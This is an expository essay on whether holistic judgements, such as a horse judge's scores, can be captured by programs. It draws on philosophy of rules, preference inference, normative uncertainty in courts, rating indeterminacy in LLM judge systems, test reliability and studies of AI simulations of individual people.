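Programs handled features like this long before they learned from photographs. In 1979 Berliner's backgammon program, BKG 9.8, beat the world champion, Luigi Villa. Players normally try to avoid being hit, because a hit piece has to start again. But in one position in the final game, the program had a strong defence, and being hit would have usefully delayed its other pieces. It made a risky move that none of the watching experts had found. Its formula gave that move 687 points, against 672 and 667 for the two moves the experts mentioned most.

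Berliner had written a fully explicit formula in which the importance of each feature varied with the rest of the position, so safety mattered less once the defence was secure. Dancy's point about features therefore counts against stated rules only if his further claim about endless conditions is also true.

A neural network can learn such a formula from examples. It consists of many simple units, each of which typically adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result only if it is above zero. Suppose a very small network has learned to score horses from marks out of ten for energy and calmness:

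A = max(0, energy + calmness − 10)

B = max(0, energy − calmness)

score = 5 + 0.3A − 0.3B

A is large when a horse is both energetic and calm, and B is large when she has more energy than calmness.

| | Energy 4 | Energy 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm mare (calmness 9) | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Nervous mare (calmness 3) | 4.7 | 3.8 |

The extra energy raises the calm mare's score and lowers the nervous one's, which no weighted sum of the two marks could do. Mathematicians proved in the late 1980s that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as we like. They showed that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them from a few hundred horses.

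Networks therefore largely overcome Polanyi's objection, because they can learn from examples without the judge stating his rule. Polanyi thought connoisseurs learn from examples too. But the examples must contain whatever the judge responds to. If he judges a horse partly by how it feels under his hand, photographs may not capture that.

Programs that learn from examples avoid the Dreyfus brothers' objection to building programs from experts' stated rules. But Hubert Dreyfus later doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had a humanlike body. That broad doubt looks weak now that programs without bodies generalise well in many tasks. A narrower worry comes from the brothers' story, possibly a legend, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but was only telling sunny days from cloudy ones. This worry still stands,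 because a network could match a person's judgements on every test photograph by relying on something that person would consider irrelevant.

Dancy's endless conditions are harder to deal with. A network has a fixed number of weights and trains on a finite record, so it could miss an exception that never came up. However, the judge also learned from a finite number of horses. In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a similar point about moral words. People learn these words from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases, so there must be some pattern for them to pick up. If people can learn the pattern, a program might too.

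McDowell could accept this and still deny that the program had codified kindness. A program that predicted everything a kind person said would also predict her lapses, and nothing in its weights would mark them as lapses. By training on examples, a developer can reproduce a person's answers without having a standard for deciding which of them are correct.

These arguments concern how the judge reaches an answer and whether anybody can write down his method, so they give no reason to think he lacks a definite answer.

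### A chess position has a value

Chess players also make judgements they can't fully explain, but a chess position has a definite value. To find it, we could start from positions where the game is over and work backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. Otherwise it is a draw. Computers have done this for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, but there are far too many positions to do it for a full board.

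Berliner thinks that people use judgement when a procedure for finding the answer exists but would take too long to run. On this view, a chess master uses judgement in place of a calculation that he can't complete. A program in the same situation can improve its own judgement by playing games and learning from who won, without copying a master.

Even in chess, though, a master may be judging something other than the position's definite value, which can only be a win, a draw or a loss. If he says that White is slightly better, he probably means that White would have the better chances in a game between people, and those chances depend partly on who is playing.

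A judge's overall score for the mare isn't obviously a substitute for a longer calculation. No later event would settle whether the score was right, as checkmate settles a game of chess. We could wait to see whether the mare stays sound or wins at dressage, but we would still have to decide how much each result counts.

Berliner's example about happiness has the same difficulty. He gives John 25 friends and $500, and Fred 20 friends and $20,000. He says most people would agree that Fred is happier, and that a formula like his handles the comparison easily. A formula would also produce an answer if Fred had only $1,000, but it isn't clear what would make that answer right. Berliner could test his backgammon weights by seeing whether the program won, but he had no similar way to test how many dollars make up for five friends.

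### Different rules can fit the same scores

Suppose a judge has scored three horses that differ only in their legs. With marks of 4, 5 and 6 for legs, they got overall scores of 5, 6 and 7. The obvious rule is

score = legs + 1

But another rule fits just as well:

score = legs + 1 − 0.5 × (legs − 4) × (legs − 5) × (legs − 6)

For each of the three horses, one of the brackets is zero, so the last part is also zero. For a horse with 7 for legs, the obvious rule gives 8 and the other rule gives 5.

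The developer can show the judge a horse with 7 for legs and see what score he gives, but infinitely many rules will also fit the four scores. Training always produces one of these rules, usually a fairly smooth one. The smoothness comes from how the developer designed the program and its training, not from the scores. Smooth rules often work well, since judges' scores seldom jump suddenly for no reason.

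In his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a deeper version of the problem. He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. All her previous answers fit both operations.

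She can't settle the matter by pointing to the rule she had in mind, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too. Even if she was always disposed to answer 125, that doesn't show that 125 was the right answer, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. The fact that addition is simpler doesn't help either. Simplicity can help us choose between two theories about what she meant, but the sceptic denies that there was any fact for the theories to be about.

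The same doubt applies to a judge who gives a very tall horse an 8. He may have kept to his old standard or departed from it by mistake. If he had never scored such a tall horse before, his earlier scores are consistent with either.

Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein replaces the missing fact with agreement in a community. We say that someone means addition if her answers generally match everyone else's. This would work less well for horse judges, because they belong to rival schools. Many philosophers reject the sceptic's conclusion, including McDowell, who argued that someone can grasp a rule without interpreting it.

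The sceptic's argument gives no reason to think horse judging is especially indeterminate, because it applies equally to arithmetic. Anyone who accepts that 68 + 57 has a definite answer must already think that the argument is flawed, or that we can still speak of correct answers even if it succeeds. The developer has a more modest problem, which is that a finite record doesn't determine what the judge would say about a new horse. The judge may still have a definite answer when he sees her.

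### Separating values from mistakes

Even if we knew what score he would give every possible horse, we might still want to know which scores reflect his values and which are mistakes. If he marks down every heavily muscled horse, he may dislike heavy muscle, or he may like muscle and keep mistaking it for fat.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle this kind of question. They describe a person with two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. A planner p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all her biases and errors. Together they produce her policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

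p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows the person's whole policy, π. Any reward function can still fit it, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. They then borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever a program does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half that of the worst possible behaviour.

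Scientists usually deal with theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair, and show that three absurd explanations of a person are among the simplest:

- She values nothing, and her planner just carries out the policy.
- She values doing exactly what the policy specifies, so everything she does is perfectly rational.
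- She values doing anything except what the policy specifies, and her planner always picks the worst action.

Suppose the simplest pair that fits her behaviour needs a program a million characters long. A short added instruction can apply that pair's planner to its reward function, which gives her policy. Another short instruction can build any of the three absurd pairs from the policy, for example by awarding one point for whatever she does and none for anything else. So the shortest program for each absurd pair is at most slightly over a million characters long.

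We can also reverse a sensible explanation of her behaviour without making it much longer. If we put a minus sign in front of all her values, and have the planner reverse them again before using them, her behaviour stays the same. For example, we can redescribe a judge who puts his favourite horse first as one who deliberately picks the horse he likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones, but they call this a conjecture. They point out that a full explanation would have to specify the exact size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational. Some participants in a study by Paul Slovic and Amos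 Tversky changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

One can object that a sensible account could be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If a person really acts from values and particular biases, the shortest program for her behaviour might have to describe both. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they start from the policy that this program produces. A similar argument would also seem to stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. They could say that the universe began with nothing and that a single law lists everything that happened next.

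This objection exposes a gap in the argument for the conjecture, but the problem of reversed values remains. The difference in length is tiny and may depend on the programming language. Reversal also matters more for values than it usually does for physics, because a program that acted on the reversed values would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone can't give a program the "normative assumptions" it needs about what people value or what counts as a mistake. For example, a developer might assume that when the judge calls one of his own scores a mistake, he is usually right. His remark is only more behaviour, but the assumption lets the program learn from it. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

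Their result doesn't rule out a program that predicts the judge's scores, since the proof assumes that the observer can already predict them perfectly. It matters when the developer wants to remove the judge's errors. It also doesn't show that the judge has no real values, because facts about his brain might distinguish values from errors even if his behaviour can't. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a further function for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. If several such functions were equally acceptable, the values themselves would be partly indeterminate.

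### Judges who don't know what they ought to do

Legal records may be better than horse show records because court judges publish their reasons, but Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that even a conscientious judge's published reasons may not be the ones that decided the case.

Cox writes about normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do and can remain even when one knows all the facts. In Cox's example, a woman overrides a runaway driverless car to save a crowd, and the car hits a cyclist, who sues her. The judge, Mann, is equally confident in two legal theories. The cyclist should win under one and the woman under the other. Under either theory, the case is clear, and deciding it the other way would be an obvious and serious wrong.

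Cox thinks it rational for the judge to flip a coin, since neither choice looks better to the judge. But the judge shouldn't mention the coin in his opinion, because both theories imply that a ruling based on a coin toss is wrong. So he gives only the reasons of the theory that won the toss. A program trained on his opinions would learn to give those reasons, although the coin decided the case.

Cox uses this example to argue against the claim that courts should prefer human judges because machines can't reveal their real reasons. Even when a judge is certain, her decision may fit several underlying theories, and we may not discover which she holds until a harder case comes up. Cox acknowledges that the example is artificial, but argues that judges who weigh their uncertainty in more sophisticated ways would also have reason to leave it out of their opinions.

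Cox also criticises developers who respond to uncertainty by choosing the most plausible theory and building it into a machine. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident in a theory that favours the defendant, and 10 per cent confident in one that favours the plaintiff. If the first theory is right, ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake that does 1 unit of harm. If the second is right, ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake that does 100 units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from ruling for the plaintiff and 10 from ruling for the defendant. A machine that followed only the more plausible theory would still rule for the defendant.

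This calculation assumes that both theories measure mistakes on the same scale. Cox points out that they may not, and doesn't claim to know how to resolve normative uncertainty in general. A machine trained to predict rulings might learn how human judges allow for their uncertainty, but Cox doubts that it would do so in a principled way.

Normative uncertainty is different from indeterminacy, because a judge can be unsure which theory is right even when the question has a definite answer. Cox's objection to choosing one theory in advance is strongest when there is a definite answer, because the machine could then get it wrong.

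Cox thinks the most important question is how much to decide at once. A driver needs some general rules in advance, such as not swerving for squirrels, because there is no time to think while driving. A court exists partly to decide hard cases, so it may do better to settle less in advance. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager showed that how much is decided at once can change the result in courts with several judges, and Cox suggests that the same problem can arise for a judge sitting alone.

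Suppose a plaintiff wins only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. A judge is equally confident in three legal theories.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break its terms? | Who wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Yes | Yes | Plaintiff |
| Theory 2 | Yes | No | Defendant |
| Theory 3 | No | Yes | Defendant |

If the judge follows the majority of the theories on each issue, she finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, so the plaintiff wins. If she follows the majority on the outcome, the defendant wins. A developer who builds a machine from the same three theories has to choose between these procedures, and none of the theories determines which to use.

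## What should a program output when there is no single answer, and how can it be tested?

When a judge has no single score for the mare, the developer still has to decide what the program will show its users. A show secretary needs one number for the results sheet, but a buyer might prefer to know that the judge would accept either a 5 or an 8. Each kind of output depends on a different assumption about the judge and needs a different test.

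| Output for the mare | What it assumes | What it costs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, such as 5 | The judge has a definite answer, or the user just needs a usable number | The user never learns about the 8s | Compare it with the average of several new scores from him |
| 60% for 5 and 40% for 8 | His future choices will resemble his past ones | Nobody can tell why he varies | Check whether scores with a predicted chance of 60% turn up 60% of the time |
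| One score for each judge, by name | Judges differ in lasting ways | Each judge has to score many horses, and the user has to choose a judge | Predict each judge's scores for new horses |
| The set of 5 and 8 | He can tell reasonable scores from unreasonable ones | He may take longer over each horse, and the set doesn't pick a winner | Ask him to mark every score he finds reasonable |
| 8 in a weak class, 5 in a strong one | The class explains the difference | Somebody has to record the class | Predict his scores in new classes |
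| A question, such as "Is she for breeding or for a child to ride?" | The user knows, and the reply would change the score | The user's time | Check that his scores differ between the two uses and are steady within each |
| No answer | Somebody else can decide | The user has to go elsewhere | Compare how often it declines with how often its other answers are wrong |

A program can pass some of these tests without having learned much. If the judge gives 30 per cent of all horses a score of 5, a program that predicts a 30 per cent chance of a 5 for every horse will get the frequency right without distinguishing between horses. A program that returns every score from 0 to 10 will always include the ones he finds reasonable. The developer therefore has to reward predictions that distinguish between horses, and penalise programs for returning too many scores.

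One network can score by name for all the judges, processing the photographs once and using a separate output for each judge, so that Anna's liking for the mare affects only Anna's score. This separates lasting disagreements between judges from one judge's wavering, whereas a pooled 60/40 prediction mixes the two.

Declining to answer makes sense when a wrong answer costs more than no answer. Suppose a wrong score costs a buyer $100 on average, and waiting for a human judge costs him $30. If the program gives a score of 5 a probability of 60 per cent, reporting that score has an expected cost of 0.4 × $100 = $40, so the program should decline. At 75 per cent, the expected cost falls to $25, so it should answer.

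Asking the buyer a question may cost less than either option. Suppose the judge always gives the mare 8 for breeding and 5 for a child to ride. If the buyer can explain what he wants in $5 worth of time, the program should ask him. But if the judge's scores vary for reasons unrelated to the mare's use, the answer won't help and the buyer will have wasted the $5.

The $40 figure also depends on one of the two scores being wrong. If the judge finds both reasonable, the buyer could rely on either, and a program that declines to answer makes him pay $30 unnecessarily. The 60 per cent figure doesn't show whether the judge finds both reasonable, so it isn't enough to decide whether the program should answer.

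### Two judges with the same record

Two judges might each give the mare a score of 5 in 60 per cent of their scorings and 8 in the rest. The first judge keeps changing his mind. Each time he scores her, he is sure of his score and would call the other score wrong. The second finds both scores reasonable every time, but writes down one because the form has room for only one.

A program that predicts 60/40 matches both judges' records perfectly. More scores won't tell the judges apart, because a million from each would still split 60/40.

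The judges would, however, answer differently if asked whether the other score would also have been reasonable. The judge who changes his mind would always say no, while his colleague would always say yes. If each judge wrote 5 this morning and the program returns 8, it has contradicted the judge who changes his mind but not his colleague. An ordinary test of the program would count a mistake in both cases.

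### From gold labels to response sets

For a long time, developers mostly treated differences between people's ratings as noise and removed them by taking an average or a majority vote. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that many disagreements over whether one sentence follows from another persisted when they collected more ratings or varied how much context people saw. In 2022 Barbara Plank argued that such "human label variation" affects how developers should collect data, train programs and test them.

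One alternative to a gold label is a soft label, which records the share of people who chose each option. A soft label of 60/40 contains more information than a single rating of 5, but it still comes from people who had to pick one option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers lose by collecting ratings this way. The paper focuses on judge systems, language models that rate other programs' answers in place of people. Developers usually check a judge system by measuring how well its ratings agree with people's.

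Guerdan and colleagues explain forced choices by starting from each person's stable response set, meaning the options she would consistently endorse if she rated carefully. Error can change this set, for example when she overlooks an option. If more than one option remains, she then has to select one. In symbols,

forced choices = F × (E × θ)

Here θ lists the share of people with each stable response set. E is a table of the chances that error turns one set into another, and F is a table of the chances that a person with a given set picks each option.

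Suppose 100 people rate the mare, and the only scores anyone considers are 5 and 8. A quarter of those who would accept both scores overlook the 8.

| | Accept only 5 | Accept only 8 | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On careful reflection | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| After some overlook the 8 | 45 | 25 | 30 |

If the 30 people who still accept both scores split evenly when they have to choose, 60 people will pick the 5 and 40 will pick the 8. On careful reflection, though, 75 people would accept the 5 and 65 would accept the 8. These figures add up to 140, an average of 1.4 accepted scores per person.

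Nobody can tell from the 60 and the 40 alone which scores each person would accept. The result would be the same if 60 people accepted only the 5 and 40 accepted only the 8, or if all 100 accepted both and 60 happened to pick the 5. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many mixtures of response sets fit the same forced choices unless the form has an option for every possible set. With a yes/no question, a developer can fix this by adding "maybe" and telling people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A scale from 0 to 10 has 2,047 possible sets, so it is easier to let people tick every score they would accept.

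### Choosing the wrong program

Forced choices can make a worse program look better. Suppose a developer runs two programs on the mare many times. Program A accepts only a score of 5 in 60 per cent of its runs and only a score of 8 in the rest. Program B produces the same response sets as the 100 people do on careful reflection, but always picks the 8 when it must choose between two acceptable scores.

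| | People | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick 5 when forced | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Pick 8 when forced | 40% | 40% | 65% |
| Accept 5 | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Accept 8 | 65% | 40% | 65% |

A developer who compares forced choices will prefer program A, because its choices match people's exactly. But if a buyer wants to know whether most people would accept an 8, program A gives the wrong answer and program B gives the right one. The developer would have chosen program B by comparing acceptance rates instead.

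Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The tasks covered properties such as the relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity of a text. For each measure of agreement with people, they took the top-ranked judge system and checked how well it filtered out unacceptable texts and estimated the share of texts with a given property. A text counted as toxic, for example, if the share of raters who would accept "toxic" reached the developer's chosen threshold. The systems selected using forced-choice agreement did up to 31 per cent worse than those selected using response sets.

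The models made forced choices in very different ways. When a model had picked the negative option for a summary's fluency, the chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models. In the same task, Guerdan and colleagues found that one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many texts were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. In an example from the documentation for the software behind *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, forced-choice agreement ranked the best judge system fourth.

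The losses were not always this large. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a common forced-choice measure picked the same system as the practical test did. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who picked one option would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on the models' behaviour. The 31 per cent is the largest loss they found under those assumptions, and it doesn't measure how often people actually find two ratings reasonable.

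A developer who already has a large set of forced choices doesn't need to start again. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items with both forced choices and response sets were enough to estimate how people choose from their response sets. Systems selected using these estimates did almost as well as those selected with full information. But the method assumes that everyone with the same response set chooses in the same way. That assumption fails if, when they can't decide, one judge always writes down the lower number and another always writes down the higher one.

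The acceptance rates also describe a group. Guerdan and colleagues count settled disagreement between people as indeterminacy, along with cases where one person accepts several ratings. If half of the judges accept only a 5 and half accept only an 8, each rating has an acceptance rate of 50 per cent, even though every judge has one answer.

Guerdan and colleagues proposed reporting a range of accuracy when a developer knows only roughly how many items have more than one correct answer. For example, suppose a program matches the judge's recorded score for 70 of 100 horses, and the judge would have accepted a second score for at most 20 of the 100. Up to 20 of the program's 30 misses could then also be acceptable, so its accuracy is between 70 and 90 per cent, assuming the record has no errors.

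### How well can a program predict an inconsistent judge?

Even a perfect program can't match every score from a judge who scores the same horse differently at different times. In test theory, his true score for a horse is his long-run average for it. Suppose his true scores for different horses have a variance of 64, and his errors are unrelated to them and have a variance of 36. His actual scores then have a variance of 100. Two sets of his scores have only the true scores in common, so his reliability, which is the correlation between the two sets, is 64/100, or 0.64.

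A correlation is the covariance of two sets of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. If a program returns his true scores exactly, the covariance between its output and his actual scores is 64. The standard deviations are 8 and 10, so the correlation is

64 / (8 × 10) = 0.80 = √0.64

The highest correlation we can expect between a program's output and a judge's single scores is therefore the square root of the judge's reliability, which is higher than the reliability itself. A perfect program would predict his next scores better than his previous scores do, because his previous scores contain errors that the program's output doesn't.

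The developer can raise the limit by testing the program against averages of the judge's repeated scores. If the judge scores every horse four times, the averages have a reliability of about 0.88, and a perfect program should correlate with them at about 0.94.

The limit applies to programs that are given data only on the horse being scored. If the judge's "errors" come from the other horses in the class, a program that also has data on those horses can predict some of the errors and do better than 0.80. The developer could also overestimate the limit if the judge remembered his earlier scores, because he would then look more reliable than he is.

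Reaching the limit doesn't show that the judge has a definite answer, because to reach it a program would have to return 6.2, his average for the mare.

Rates of exact agreement behave differently from correlations. Two of the judge's scores for the mare will match 52 per cent of the time, but a program that always returns 5 will match his score 60 per cent of the time. A judge's agreement with himself is therefore a useful comparison, but a program can exceed it by knowing only his most common answer.

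### When the program varies too

If the program's own scores vary from run to run, the limit falls to

√(judge's reliability × program's reliability)

With a reliability of 0.64 for the judge and 0.81 for the program, the highest correlation we could expect is 0.72.

Language models often vary this much or more. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* collected repeated ratings from 12 models for two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The steadiest models gave their own most frequent score in 70 to 80 per cent of runs, and the least steady in only 40 to 50 per cent. The equivalent figure for the judge who gives the mare six 5s and four 8s is 60 per cent, although that is for one difficult horse. The models were all openly available and from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be steadier.

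The models also gave high scores to nearly everything, which produced many ties. On a five-point scale, one version of Meta's Llama model scored the better of two responses higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs and tied the two in another 42.5 per cent. GPT-4 chose which response counted as better, and people might have chosen differently.

A developer can remove the variation by reporting the average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of drawing one at random. This gives the same number every time and breaks most ties. In tests on pairs of responses, it raised average accuracy by up to five percentage points.

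### A thousand people and their simulations

Researchers have tested whether programs, often called "digital twins", can imitate particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later, they repeated all three.

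Park and colleagues gave a language model information about each person and told it to answer as that person would. For some simulations, they provided only demographic details such as age, race and political party. For others, they provided the interview, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both. They removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview or with one another, so that the model couldn't copy the answers.

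The first version of the study reported that simulations based on interviews were 85 per cent accurate on the survey. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this means that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as those people matched their own answers two weeks later, not that they got 85 per cent of the answers right. Park and colleagues have since revised the study using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the new results, and its last column gives each figure divided by the participants' own consistency.

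| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column makes weak predictions look impressive, because a program can score 75 per cent by giving everyone the most common answer, without using any information about the individual. A more informative measure seems to be how much of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency a simulation closes. Demographics close about a twentieth of the gap, interviews half, and interviews and survey answers together two thirds.

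Part of the remaining gap comes from the participants' inconsistency. On questions with ordered answers, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.76, so even a perfect simulation should reach only about 0.87. The simulation with both interview and survey answers reached 0.64. After correcting for inconsistency in both the people and the simulation, Park and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.74. Most of the gap to a perfect correlation remains after this correction, so the simulation was also missing something stable about these people.

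The participants were very consistent on the personality test, where their two results correlated at 0.95. The simulation with both sources reached 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the one using demographics. In the economic games, the extra information didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation with both sources missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). People's own choices changed by 0.21 over the two weeks.

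Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If the same is true of horse judges, asking a judge about his standards could be a poor substitute for watching him place a class.

### Does the simulation resemble the person or the average?

Peng and colleagues had found that digital twins could resemble a generic person more than the individual they were supposed to imitate. Park and colleagues checked for this by running generic simulations, which had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic ones 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic ones 64 per cent of the time and with the real person 73 per cent of the time.

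Even these better simulations made people look too orderly. Their answers varied only 87 per cent as much as the participants' did, and the average absolute correlation between pairs of answers was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for real people. A program that imitates a horse judge could have the same fault. If it learned that he usually likes good legs and good balance, it might miss the occasional horse that he likes for only one of them.

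A program can also match a whole population while being wrong about most of the people in it. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) describes work by Maier and colleagues, who used language models to imitate 57 surveys about personal care products. The overall spread of the models' answers came close to the real one, reaching 90 per cent of human test–retest reliability. Vera Pichardo points out that errors about individuals can cancel out in such a comparison.

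If 60 judges give the mare a 5 and 40 give her an 8, a program could predict the right number of each score but assign all the 8s to judges who gave a 5. It would then be right about only 20 of the 100 judges. That wouldn't matter to someone who wants to know how a crowd will react to the mare, but it would make the program useless for imitating any one judge.

### Testing against what happens next

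All these tests measure how well a program agrees with people, which may be the wrong target when there is an outcome to check. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 55,000 forecasts of world events, each with a written explanation, to find out whether a language model could predict a forecast's accuracy from its explanation.

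Karvetski and colleagues asked the model for 60 separate scores rather than an overall impression. It rated the explanation for each forecast on a three-point scale for each of 60 patterns, such as whether the forecaster used past frequencies or oversimplified the problem. A formula then combined the scores. On forecasts that people had also rated, the formula's results correlated with accuracy at 0.23, and the human ratings at 0.07. Both figures are low, partly because even a well-reasoned forecast can turn out badly. When the researchers averaged over many forecasts by the same person, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.40.

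The human raters seem to have been impressed by length. Their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy. A program that copied these raters faithfully would have learned to reward long explanations, and it would still have scored well on a test of agreement with them. In a separate set of forecasts, however, human ratings of helpfulness predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the formula did.

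Karvetski and colleagues also report that the scores were stable across different language models and changes in the wording of the instructions. Models vary more when they give a single overall rating. Narrow questions may be easier to answer consistently, and combining 60 answers lets some of the errors cancel. But combining them this way also makes the method less holistic, because a formula sets how much each pattern counts.
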